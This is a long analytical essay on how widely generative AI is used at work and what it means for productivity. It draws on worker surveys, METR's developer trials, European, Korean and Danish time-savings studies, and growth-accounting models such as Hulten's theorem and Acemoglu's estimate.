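Chat logs cover only people who use AI, so they cannot show what share of a profession uses it. Bick and colleagues instead surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked for each worker's occupation and showed them the ten most important tasks for that job, taken from O*NET, a US government database of about 2,000 detailed work activities. Workers ticked the tasks they regularly performed, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. The adoption rate for a task is the share of people performing it who use AI for it.

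The researchers call the result "widespread but shallow." At least a fifth of workers use generative AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but a majority do in only about 40 percent. Fewer than 3 percent of individual tasks have an adoption rate above half, and the highest rate is 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. About 79 percent of software developers and 80 percent of chief executives use the tools, but for different parts of the job. Fewer than 8 percent of receptionists use them, compared with the 54 percent implied by widely used predictions of which jobs AI can help.

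What surprised me most in the data is how little the task matters.

The task itself explains only about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Also accounting for the individual worker raises that to 44 percent, and age, education, race and sex explain hardly any of the increase. Two people with the same duties often differ in their AI use because only one of them has got into the habit.

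Bick and colleagues think that experience explains part of this. Among current users in comparable jobs, people who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, or about 9 percent of the average number of tasks. Early starters may be keener on AI, so the researchers also looked at workers whose other duties were ones that people elsewhere commonly do with AI. For these workers, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of other tasks done with AI was associated with a rise of five to seven points in the chance of using it for the task in question. The test assumes that, within a broad occupation, people keen on AI are no more likely than others to have duties suited to it. Finer occupational categories leave too little variation to run the test properly. If the researchers are right, some of today's light users will use AI for more tasks as they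 gain experience.

The survey is also limited because a tick records only that AI regularly helps with a task, so AI drafting a whole report counts the same as AI suggesting its title.

### Why chat logs can mislead about jobs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published classifications of chats by work task, and researchers have used such data to estimate which occupations AI affects most. Bick and colleagues distrust this method. In their framework, the number of chats about a task is a product:

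*chats about a task = the task's share of all work × the share of people doing it who use AI × the chats needed each time*

If two tasks are equally common and have equal shares of AI users, a task that takes ten messages will still appear ten times as often in the logs as one that takes a single message. Working out the share of users from the number of messages therefore requires knowing how common the task is and how many messages it takes.

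The classifications are also based on the text of a conversation, usually without knowledge of the person's occupation. When an economics professor asks for help with data for a research project, she is, in O*NET's terms, researching a topic in her area of expertise. But the text looks more like "analyze data to identify trends", which O*NET does not list among economics professors' tasks. As a result, chats are concentrated in a few generic categories. More than 15 percent of the OpenAI chats are classified as editing written materials, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. The ten largest of 332 task groups account for 46 to 61 percent of chats, depending on the company, but only 22 percent of AI-assisted tasks in the survey. The correlations between the companies' classifications are also low, between 0.08 and 0.38.

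However, one task group accounts for at least half of the squared difference between the survey and each company's data, and the sources agree more on how tasks rank than on their exact shares. The survey probably also makes use look more evenly spread than it is, because each worker sees only ten tasks and every tick counts equally. The criticism mainly weakens precise claims about occupations. It has less effect on the finding that most ChatGPT messages are private, which doesn't depend on O*NET categories.

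### Paying users and heavy users

Few of ChatGPT's users pay for it. Epoch AI collected reports of 6 million paying users out of 110 million in January 2024, and 20 million out of 500 million in April 2025, so the share fell from about 5.5 to 4 percent. By July 2025 there were 35 million consumer subscribers, or about 5 percent of weekly users. These figures are more than a year old, and OpenAI has since added Go, a cheaper plan that may have raised the share.

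In 2025, free users mostly got models well short of the best available, or strict limits on the stronger ones. Someone who formed an opinion of AI on a free plan that year could have a badly outdated view of what the technology could do. The gap narrowed somewhat when GPT-5 began automatically sending hard questions to a reasoning model.

Heavy users' share of the total is harder to establish. In December 2025 Epoch AI wrote that it did not know what share of the text ChatGPT processes comes from a small group of "power users". Very different patterns of use could produce the average of 26 messages a week. If 90 people in 100 sent five messages each and the other ten sent 215, the average would be 26, but the median would be five, and a tenth of the users would send more than four fifths of the messages. Workplace data suggest this kind of imbalance. Weekly users get AI help for an average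 of more than six hours a week, while the most common answer among executives is an hour or less. The two surveys cover different people, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is consistent with a minority of heavy users pulling up the average.

### Benefits that GDP leaves out

Private use can be worth a great deal to people and still add almost nothing to gross domestic product (GDP), which mostly adds up goods and services at the prices people pay, because a free answer has no price. When a father uses a free chatbot to help his daughter with algebra, GDP stays the same. If he cancels her paid tutor, GDP falls, even though the family is better off. A $20 monthly subscription adds $20 a month whether the subscriber would have paid $21 or $200. Advertising on free accounts brings OpenAI revenue, but it adds to GDP mainly through the prices of the goods and services advertised.

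*Consumer surplus* is the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. For free services, economists estimate it by asking how much money people would accept to go without the service for, say, a month. They offer different amounts to different people and record how many refuse each one, which gives a demand curve. In some experiments, they pay a few participants to give up the service and check that they do, so that people's answers have real consequences.

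The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson applied this method to generative AI in The Wall Street Journal in August 2025. American users wanted $98 on average to give up the tools for a month. Multiplying that by 82 million users and twelve months gave about $97 billion for 2024. The estimate is rough because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few enthusiasts can greatly raise an average. But the number of users has grown a lot since 2024, so the total is probably larger now.

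The number of users is one of the two main inputs to the $97 billion estimate of AI's benefit, and official output statistics miss nearly all of that benefit. Hundreds of millions of new users may well have made the world better off, even if productivity never moves. But $97 billion was about 0.3 percent of American GDP in 2024, which is small compared with what the claim that AI is transforming the economy implies.

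## What studies of AI at work have measured

American workers estimate that generative AI saves them 2.2 percent of all work hours. They are comparing a real week with an imagined one without AI, and the estimate leaves out what they did with the saved time. Researchers have tried to check the savings by timing people who work with and without the tools, and to learn where the saved hours went by looking at output, pay and breaks. They have measured large gains for some jobs and tools and none for others, and they have often struggled to find evidence that the saved time increased output.

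### Three kinds of study

In a randomized task experiment, researchers give similar tasks to two groups and let only one group use AI. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, any difference in speed or quality comes from the tool, apart from luck. But the tasks are usually short and chosen by the researchers, and the experiment ends when the tasks are done. If a tool cuts the time spent on certain tasks by 40 percent, and those tasks fill a tenth of someone's week, it saves 4 percent of the week. The experiment can't show what the person does with that time.

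Companies often introduce software to some teams before others, so researchers can use a second method, comparing the two groups' gains. Suppose the early teams go from 20 cases a day to 24 while the teams still waiting go from 20 to 21. Researchers take the waiting teams' gain as what would have happened anyway, so they estimate the effect at three cases a day. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It measures real work over months, but only in one firm, and it overstates the effect if managers give the tool first to teams that were already improving faster.

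Studies that use surveys or administrative records, such as payroll data, cover many workplaces at once. Of the three kinds of study, only these come close to describing a whole economy. But the people who use AI chose to use it and may differ from those who didn't. Surveys also depend on what people believe about their own work. Payroll records don't, but they contain only pay and hours, not how much anyone produced.

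### Writing and customer support

In the best-known task experiment, run in early 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own line of work. Half of them could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Philip Lane, the chief economist of the European Central Bank, said in a speech (ECB, 2026) that the time taken fell by 40 percent, quality rose by 18 percent, and the weaker writers gained most. The graders worked in the same occupations and did not know who had used AI, so the quality result doesn't depend on the writers' opinions of their own work.

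Lane's other example was a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of an AI tool introduced in stages to more than 5,000 customer-support agents. The agents answered technical questions by text chat for a company that sells business software. The tool followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained far more, while the best agents got slightly faster and their quality slipped a little. The researchers think the tool learned the best agents' habits from their chats and passed them on to everyone else.

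The support tool ran on a version of GPT-3, and most agents got it in the winter of 2020–21, nearly two years before ChatGPT. Later models are much better, so the same agents would probably gain more today, but it is less clear that other workers would. Support chats are short, similar to one another, and conducted entirely in text, and the computer records whether the customer's problem was solved. Few office jobs are like that, and an accountant or a project manager could use a far better model and still gain less than 15 percent.

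### Felt speed and measured speed

Programmers also do much of their work in text, and they took up AI early. In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they expected to take an hour or two, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming at the time.

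Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, was 2 to 39 percent longer, according to a later update (METR, 2026). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, an error of about 40 percentage points.

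These developers knew their code well after years of working on it, so the AI had less to contribute. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions and spent time reading and correcting what it wrote. One plausible reason they misjudged the time is that reading a draft takes less effort than writing one, and people judge time partly by effort.

The slowdown was measured among experts using early-2025 models on familiar code, and better tools have since made the result out of date. The gap between how fast the developers felt they worked and how fast they did is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how people estimate time. But a study of sixteen developers working on difficult code can't be used to correct office workers' estimates of the time a chatbot saves them on an email, and the customer-support study shows that measured gains can be large.

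### Why newer trials are harder to run

During 2025, many developers moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can plan a programming job and carry it out over many steps with little help. In August 2025, METR started a second trial to measure the difference this made. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

Among the returning developers, tasks with AI took 18 percent less time, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among the new developers, they took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero. Taken at face value, the returning developers went from slower with AI to faster in under a year. The researchers think that developers in early 2026 probably did get more help from AI than a year before, but they call their data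 very weak evidence for the size of that increase.

A larger share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer reported avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks removes large gains from the average, so the result is probably lower than the true effect.

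Timing the tasks was also a problem, because developers often did something else while an agent worked and then could not tell how long the first task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

In this case, wide adoption made the effect of AI harder to measure. Researchers can fix the tasks in advance, but those tasks may not resemble real work. They can also assign people, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. This stops participants from holding back tasks, but even more AI enthusiasts will refuse to join. Shorter trials with higher pay might help, and the group is considering all of these options.

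METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and distinguished between speed and value. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful the person's work became. The two can differ widely because people do more of the tasks that AI makes faster. For example, a researcher might use an AI agent to build an interactive dashboard for her data in an afternoon, when it would have taken her weeks by hand. The gain in speed is very large, but the gain in value is smaller, because she would not have built the dashboard without AI.

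The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians on three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. So by respondents' own account, a good part of the extra speed went into work that mattered less. Surveys that measure only speed will overstate the gain in value, and most people probably think of speed when asked how much AI helps them.

There are also reasons to doubt the value figures. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, in the middle of the months when the first trial measured a slowdown. The trial covered different people doing different work, but the contrast is still a reason for doubt. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who gave at least two answers of ten times or more. It could see the published work of two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier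 gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and people who reply to a survey about AI tools are probably keener on them than most.

Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments. This may be partly because most of the experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later. METR knows of only one study that compared a survey and an experiment on the same people and the same measure, its own 2025 trial.

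### How much time ordinary workers save

Most AI users are very different from professional programmers who use agents. If the technical workers are right that AI doubled the value of their work, that is like saving half of each work week. The median AI user in the euro area reports saving about a thirteenth of the week.

In *AI adoption and the productivity promise*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, Sondermann and two colleagues (2026) estimated the time workers save with AI. They used the Bank's Consumer Expectations Survey, which questions about 20,000 people a month in 11 countries. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), the median user saved three hours a week, or 7.7 percent of median working time. But only 48.8 percent of workers both used AI and saved time with it. Multiplying the two percentages gives a saving of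 3.8 percent of all working hours.

People who used AI to write or fix computer code saved almost eight hours a week, but only about 8 percent of workers used it that way. Writing, editing and looking things up were among the most common uses and saved much less time. A few people reported very large savings, which raises the average above the median, so the total reported savings must be higher than the 3.8 percent calculated from the median. The median is still a sensible choice because the most extreme answers are probably the least reliable.

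*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a study funded by the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and also found time savings of 3.8 percent, but only among people who had used generative AI in the past week. Those people were 37.4 percent of the workforce, so the saving across all workers was 1.4 percent. About half of the users saved no time, and a small group reported savings of more than 20 percent. People with less experience in their jobs saved more, much as in the customer-support study.

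The third large source is a Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and in 2024. It covered 11 occupations in which chatbots ought to be useful, including marketing, teaching and IT support. Time savings averaged 3 percent.

| Survey | Date | Time saved by users | Time saved by all workers | What else the researchers learned |
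|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Late 2023 and 2024 | 3% on average | Not known, as the survey covers only 11 occupations | Pay and paid hours, from official records |
| Korea (Suh and Oh) | May and June 2025 | 3.8% on average | 1.4% | Workers' estimates of their output |
| Euro area (Sondermann) | 2026 | 7.7% for the median user | 3.8% | Whether users felt they did more or better work, from a separate round in June |

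The reported time savings rise with each later survey. In Korea about half of users reported saving no time, while in the euro area a year later more than nine in ten reported saving some. Better models probably explain some of the rise, but the questions also differed. The Korean researchers asked about each task separately and added up the answers, which makes users less likely to overestimate their total savings. All three figures also rest on users' own estimates, the kind that developers in METR's first trial got wrong.

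### From saved time to extra output

*Pass-through* is the share of the time saved by a tool that turns into extra output. The rest goes into slack, checking or rework. For a worker who spends saved time on more of the same work, at the new speed, the relationship is:

*extra output = pass-through × time saved ÷ time that the old work now takes*

The median European user saves three hours in a work week of about 39, so the same work now takes 36. If she spends all three hours on more of the same work, her output rises by 3 ÷ 36, or 8.3 percent. If she spends half of them that way, it rises by about 4 percent. If she takes longer breaks or polishes her slides instead, it doesn't rise, although the tool saves her the same amount of time in each case.

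In the customer-support study, most of the time saved must have gone into more work, because an agent who finishes a chat early gets another customer, and the study counted issues resolved. Most office workers don't have a queue of customers waiting. When they finish a report a day early, they often do no extra work as a result.

Suh and Oh asked Korean users to rate their current output, taking their output before AI as 100. The correlation between the time people saved and the change in their output was 0.008, practically zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and many of those attributed this to not being used to the tools yet. Suh and Oh conclude that workers used the time they saved mainly for leisure on the job. In support of this, workers who saved time were more satisfied with their jobs even when their output had not changed.

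A zero correlation between reported time savings and output is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose AI speeds up a worker's tasks and she fills the time with more of them. She could truthfully report that her weekly hours on those tasks haven't changed and that her output has risen. Someone who used the same gain to take longer breaks would report fewer hours and no extra output. Both gained equally, but the data would show more output where less time was saved. How informative the correlation is therefore depends on whether people reported the time a task needs or the time they spent on it.

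If the Korean users reported the time needed, their data put a rough ceiling on pass-through. Full pass-through would mean that each extra percent of time saved raised output by about one percent. The estimated increase was zero, with a margin of error reaching about a third of a percent, so pass-through among those users would be below about a third. That ceiling is too low, though, because errors in people's guesses of the time they saved shrink the measured link with output towards zero.

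The Danish researchers linked their surveys to official records and compared changes in earnings and hours between people who took up chatbots and people who didn't. Because keen users may be ambitious people whose pay was already rising, they also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with workers whose employers did not. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The data ruled out effects larger than 1 percent, according to the abstract of Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 version.

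Later versions follow the same workers for longer. According to its summary, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses records through December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out effects above 2 percent at that point, according to an updated abstract. The absence of an effect also holds for heavy users, early adopters and people who reported large gains. Work did change, as people took on new tasks, such as overseeing AI, and some moved to other occupations.

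If users saved 3 percent of their time and all of that gain reached their pay, pay would have risen by about 3 percent, which both versions exclude. The 1 percent limit means that at most about a third of the gain reached pay, and the 2 percent limit allows up to two thirds. Payroll records would not show any extra output that employers kept without raising pay. The Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots had not yet changed what people earn or how long they work, but it does not show how much more they produced. It also covers models only up to 2024, before agents.

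European workers were more positive in the June 2026 survey, which the Bank presented in the blog post *AI, jobs and prices* (Meyer, 2026). Among those who used AI at work, 56 percent said they completed more work and 47 percent said their work was better, according to *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* (Hürriyet Daily News). Most of those who reported completing more work said AI helped them find or process information. Those who reported no increase most often blamed the extra time needed to check and correct the results.

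The 56 percent does not establish high pass-through, because the survey did not ask how much more people did. Someone who got through one more email a week could say yes. Checking was the most common reason for seeing no gain, but, as EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) pointed out, the survey did not record how long people spent checking.

Most survey questions leave it to workers whether to subtract the time they spend checking AI output when they report how much time AI saved them. If a worker subtracts it, her reported saving is already net, and checking doesn't reduce pass-through any further. If she considers only how fast the draft appeared, the checking time still has to be deducted later. Much of the checking may also fall on a colleague who has to read a longer report, and workers' estimates of their own time don't include that.

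### Hidden gains and better work

One possible reply to the evidence of low pass-through is that workers hide their gains. An employee who finishes a five-hour task in three hours has good reason to keep quiet, since telling the boss may lead to more work or a smaller team.

Employees probably often hide from their employers how much time AI saves them. This explains low pass-through from time saved to output, but it gives no reason to think that pass-through is higher than measured. Time that an employee hides and spends on herself adds nothing to output, and the Korean respondents were quite willing to tell an online survey how much time they saved. Hidden gains do suggest that output could rise quickly once employers found out and changed targets or pay. Suh and Oh think that realizing the gains will probably take organizational changes like these, which reward people for producing more.

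Self-employed people offer a good test of whether workers hide the time AI saves them, because they have no boss to hide it from. If hiding is the main reason for low pass-through, self-employed users should turn much more of their saved time into output than employees do. The euro-area survey covered both groups, so the Bank could compare their answers about extra work. The Danish evidence already counts somewhat against hiding, because earnings did not rise even in jobs with flexible pay, where people who produce more have a reason to show it.

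The second reply is that people spend the saved time doing the work better. A teacher might use an extra hour to give more careful feedback, and a lawyer might reread the contract. Some developers in METR's second trial said that the quality of their work, or the amount of testing and documentation they did, differed depending on whether they could use AI, though METR did not report in which direction. Counts of finished tasks leave out changes in quality, and national statistics often miss better quality in services too. If people spend much of the saved time on quality, pass-through is higher than the counts indicate.

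The June survey doesn't show how many users felt some gain, because it asked about quantity and quality separately. The 56 percent who said they did more and the 47 percent who said they did better work must overlap by at least three points, and the smaller group could lie entirely within the larger. The share who felt some gain could therefore be anywhere from 56 to 100 percent, and up to 44 percent may have gained only in quality. Self-reported quality is also a weak measure, since people can misjudge even how fast they work.

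Noy and Zhang's method would do better. Graders who don't know which documents involved AI can rate samples of real work from before and after a team gets the tool. Companies also keep records of errors, returned work and complaints, all of which should fall if people spend the time on quality. Logs of when people open and edit documents could show how long they spend checking. The most convincing study would combine these measures, giving AI to randomly chosen teams for several months and recording both how much each team delivered and how good it was.

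Comparisons between industries hint that not all of the saved time is lost. *Mind the Gap* (Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen, 2026) compared surveys of workers and firms in Europe and the United States. It found that AI saves many workers meaningful amounts of time, and that productivity has recently grown faster in industries where more people use AI. This pattern would be unlikely if pass-through were close to zero everywhere and the industries were otherwise alike. But the heaviest users include technology companies, whose productivity was growing quickly long before workers used chatbots.

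## Calculating an economy-wide effect from the number of users

Anyone who knows how much time AI saves its users can estimate the effect on a whole economy by multiplying four numbers:

*productivity gain = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent with it × time saved per hour of use × pass-through*

In symbols, *g = u × h × s × p*. The FRED Blog reports the latest American survey figures for *u*, *h* and *s*, from Bick, Blandin and Deming.

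| Symbol | Factor | United States, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | Share of workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% |
| *h* | Share of those workers' hours spent with it | 16% |
| *s* | Time saved for each hour of use | 34%, or about 21 minutes |
| *p* | Share of the saved time that turns into extra output | Not known |

Multiplying the first three gives 2.2 percent of all work hours. This result is guaranteed because the survey measures assisted hours (6.3 percent) and saved hours (2.2 percent) directly, and *h* and *s* come from dividing one figure by another. If all the saved time became output, American workers would produce 2.2 percent more per hour than they would without AI, and if half of it did, they would produce 1.1 percent more.

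A user count gives at most *u*, and often not even that. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, for example, include people without jobs and people who use it only at home.

With *u* fixed at 39.2 percent, the estimated gain still ranges from 0.12 percent, which national statistics would never pick up, to 6.5 percent, which is several years' worth of ordinary productivity growth, depending on the values used for the other factors. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) could only place weekly users' AI time in late 2024 between 6 and 25 percent of their hours, because the survey's answer brackets were so broad. Each hour with the tool saved 9 minutes for the customer-support agents, who resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, and 40 minutes for Noy and Zhang's writers, who finished in 40 percent less time. The range also assumes pass-through of between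 a third and one.

The wording of the survey question makes pass-through harder to account for than the formula implies. The survey asks workers how many more hours they would have needed to do last week's work without AI. A worker who used AI to finish early and then took a long lunch would answer zero if she took the question literally, because she could have done the same work without AI by skipping the lunch. If everyone answered this way, the 2.2 percent would already exclude slack. Most people probably report how much time the tool saved them, in which case slack still has to be deducted.

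The formula also gives a level, while forecasters usually argue about growth. AI adds to growth only while the product of the four factors is rising. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, American workers saved 1.41 percent of their hours at the end of 2024, 1.81 percent in spring 2025 and 2.17 percent in spring 2026. The figure barely moved between the last two quarters. If it stayed at 2.17 percent, AI would add nothing to growth through this channel, however many people used it.

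### Updating the 2025 estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor did a version of this calculation in 2025. Narayanan's slides convert the 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours that generative AI took up in 2024 into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That conversion came from Bick, Blandin and Deming's own study. As quoted in VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*, they assumed that AI raises productivity by 25 percent on the tasks it assists, the median of five randomized studies, so the gain is a quarter of the share of work hours. The calculation omits pass-through, which amounts to setting it at one.

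*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for relying on slanted relative measures. I think it was right to use hours instead of users, because the formula uses hours. But the estimate quickly became outdated. With 6.3 percent of hours assisted, the same 25 percent gives 1.6 percent, nearly twice the top of the old range.

| Time saved per hour of use | All saved time becomes output | Half does | A third does |
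|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (early trials) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 34% (workers' own estimates) | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

Part of the apparent rise comes from better measurement. The estimated share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 0.5 to 3.5 percent in August 2024 to 1.3 to 5.4 percent in November. The St. Louis Fed says that use hardly changed between the two surveys, but the November questionnaire offered more detailed answer choices. It is safer to compare figures within the later series, where the share rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent.

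The time saved per hour of use has not grown in that series. It was between 34 and 39 percent at the start, depending on which quarter's savings are compared with the first figure for hours, and it is 34 percent now. This is odd, given how much the models improved over that period. New users may be diluting the gains of experienced ones, or people may still be using chatbots for the same tasks, such as polishing emails. The survey may also be missing the largest gains, especially among heavy users.

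### Many light users or a few heavy ones

Suppose two workforces each have 1,000 people working 40 hours a week. In the first, 400 people use AI for two hours a week and save 15 minutes per hour of use. In the second, 20 people use AI for 20 hours a week and save 30 minutes per hour of use. Both workforces save 200 hours a week, or 0.5 percent of total working time, but a survey would find 40 percent adoption in the first and 2 percent in the second.

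If the 20 heavy users went from 20 hours a week to 30, the total saving would rise by half, but the adoption rate would stay at 2 percent. Getting the same increase from light users would require 200 more people to adopt the tools.

Real workforces include both jobs where AI saves a lot of time and jobs where it saves little. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* series, workers in computing and mathematical jobs saved 2.6 to 3.8 percent of their hours between late 2024 and autumn 2025, about double the average for all workers. The St. Louis Fed found that people in personal service jobs saved 0.4 percent. One more adopter in a software firm therefore probably adds as much to the economy-wide effect as several in a hair salon, and the difference is probably larger still after accounting for pay.

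Even these figures probably understate heavy use, because the survey's highest answer is "more than 4" hours saved a week. Someone who saves 25 hours gives the same answer as someone who saves five. About a fifth of weekly users chose that answer in November 2024. OpenAI's customer survey of 9,000 employees at roughly 100 organizations found heavy users reporting savings of more than 10 hours a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI survey shows major productivity surge among customers*, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in that number. If a fifth of weekly users are still in the top group, each extra hour in that group's true average would add 0.2 percent of all American work hours to the total, so an underestimate of five hours would add one percentage point.

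### From hours to costs

Hours are a crude unit, since an hour of a surgeon's time costs far more than an hour of a receptionist's. Economists usually work with costs instead, using Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten.

The reasoning is short. Suppose that the tasks AI helps with make up a share *c* of a company's costs, and that AI cuts the cost of those tasks by a fraction *k*, after paying for the AI itself. The company can now produce the same output for 1 − *ck* of what it used to spend. Each dollar therefore buys 1 ÷ (1 − *ck*) times as much output, which for small savings is close to 1 + *ck*. So:

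*gain in total factor productivity ≈ affected tasks' share of costs × cost saving on those tasks*

If the affected tasks are 10 percent of costs and AI makes them 30 percent cheaper, the gain is about 3 percent (more precisely, 3.1). Hulten's theorem extends this to an economy in which firms buy from each other. Firms will also rearrange their work in response, but this adds little if the change is small and they were already producing at close to the lowest cost.

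The survey formula can be converted into this one in two steps. Weighting each worker's hours by pay turns *u × h* into the share of the national wage bill that goes on AI-assisted work, and multiplying that by labour's share of total costs gives *c*. Bick, Blandin and Deming did this for November 2024. AI users earn more than average, so weighting by pay raised the time saving from 1.4 to 1.9 percent. Wages are only part of production costs, so they then multiplied by a labour share of 0.57, which gave the 1.1 percent productivity gain that the St. Louis Fed published. If neither adjustment has changed since, the 2.17 percent time saving of spring 2026 implies a productivity gain of about 1.7 percent. Both results assume full pass-through.

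### Why Acemoglu's estimate was small

The best-known use of the theorem is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing his calculation with a rival one, breaks the formula into four inputs: the share of tasks AI can do, the fraction of those where using it makes economic sense, labour's share of costs, and the gain per task. In Acemoglu's version, the first two multiply to 4.6 percent of all tasks, weighted by pay. The labour share is 0.57, and the gain per task, taken from early experiments, is 27 percent.

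*4.6% × 27% × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%*

That is the gain in total factor productivity over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He forecasts a larger gain in output, 0.9 to 1.6 percent, because firms would also invest more.

According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Daron Acemoglu's empirical choices in 2024 and estimated a productivity gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. With the same labour share and the same 27 percent gain per task that he used, AI would have to help with about 45 percent of all tasks within ten years to produce a gain that large. If the gain per task were 40 percent, 31 percent of tasks would be enough. Neither share is outlandish, which is why economists can use the same equation and reach estimates that differ tenfold.

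Two of Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. His 4.6 percent was meant to cover a decade, but by spring 2026 American workers were already using generative AI in 6.3 percent of their hours. This comparison slightly favours AI, since those hours include time people wasted on it. The 27 percent gain comes from experiments with models of the GPT-3.5 generation and earlier, and it is out of date at least for programmers. Technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 estimated that AI raised the value of their work by 40 to 100 percent. Even if they exaggerate, agents can now do whole tasks that the early tools could only help with. AI progress has not made his labour share out of date so far.

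The economy may already have had the entire 0.7 percent gain that Acemoglu estimated for ten years. If the current time saving is worth 1.7 percent at full pass-through, the economy has reached that gain as long as a little over 40 percent of the saved time became output. The evidence on pass-through is too poor to say whether it did.

The yearly change in time savings is a fairer test of the rival estimates, and the growth it implies falls between them. Time savings rose by 0.36 percentage points in the year to spring 2026. After the same adjustments for pay and labour share, that adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth with full pass-through, or 0.1 with one-third pass-through.

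Another problem is that forecasts of the affected share start from researchers' judgments of which tasks AI could help with, and these overestimate use in some jobs and underestimate it in others. Bick and colleagues found that receptionists use AI far less than predicted, while 71 percent of special education teachers use it, about twice the predicted share.

### Weak links

Hulten's theorem is reliable for small changes. For large ones, the economy-wide effect depends heavily on whether the tasks that AI speeds up can substitute for the ones it doesn't.

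In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal, the O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, though the rest of the shuttle was working. Economists use the accident to illustrate production in which every step is necessary. Jones and Tonetti call the steps that hold back the rest "weak links".

A hypothetical insurer employs ten people to write reports and ten to inspect damaged houses. Each claim needs an hour of writing and an hour of inspecting, so in a 40-hour week the office settles 400 claims. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the writers could produce 4,000 reports a week, but the inspectors can still inspect only 400 houses. The office therefore still settles 400 claims a week, even though every writer uses AI daily and saves a lot of time on each report.

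The insurer can do better by retraining some writers as inspectors. Each claim now takes 1.1 hours of work instead of two, so twenty people can settle 727. But even if writing took no time at all, they could settle at most 800.

Jones and Tonetti use a less rigid version, in which being good at one task can make up slightly for being slow at another. For two tasks with outputs Y₁ and Y₂, total output is:

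*Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. At zero, the insurer can work no faster than its slowest step. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. With both tasks at 1, the formula gives an output of 0.74. Doubling the first task raises output to 0.93. Even an unlimited amount of the first task would raise output only to 1, the output of the other task.

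| Speed of report writing | Rise in output if nobody changes jobs | Rise if writers retrain as inspectors | Rise with σ = 0.3 and nobody changing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 0% | 33% | 25% |
| Ten times as fast | 0% | 82% | 34% |
| Instant | 0% | 100% | 35% |

Most of the benefit in the last column comes from the first doubling, and further improvements in AI for the same task add very little.

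There is decent evidence that the economy has worked like this in the past. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that the computer on your desk is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but you are not 100 million times more productive. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income going to computers rose to about 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it. Their value of 0.3 also matches the average in a review of studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers, though some recent estimates are as high as 0.7.

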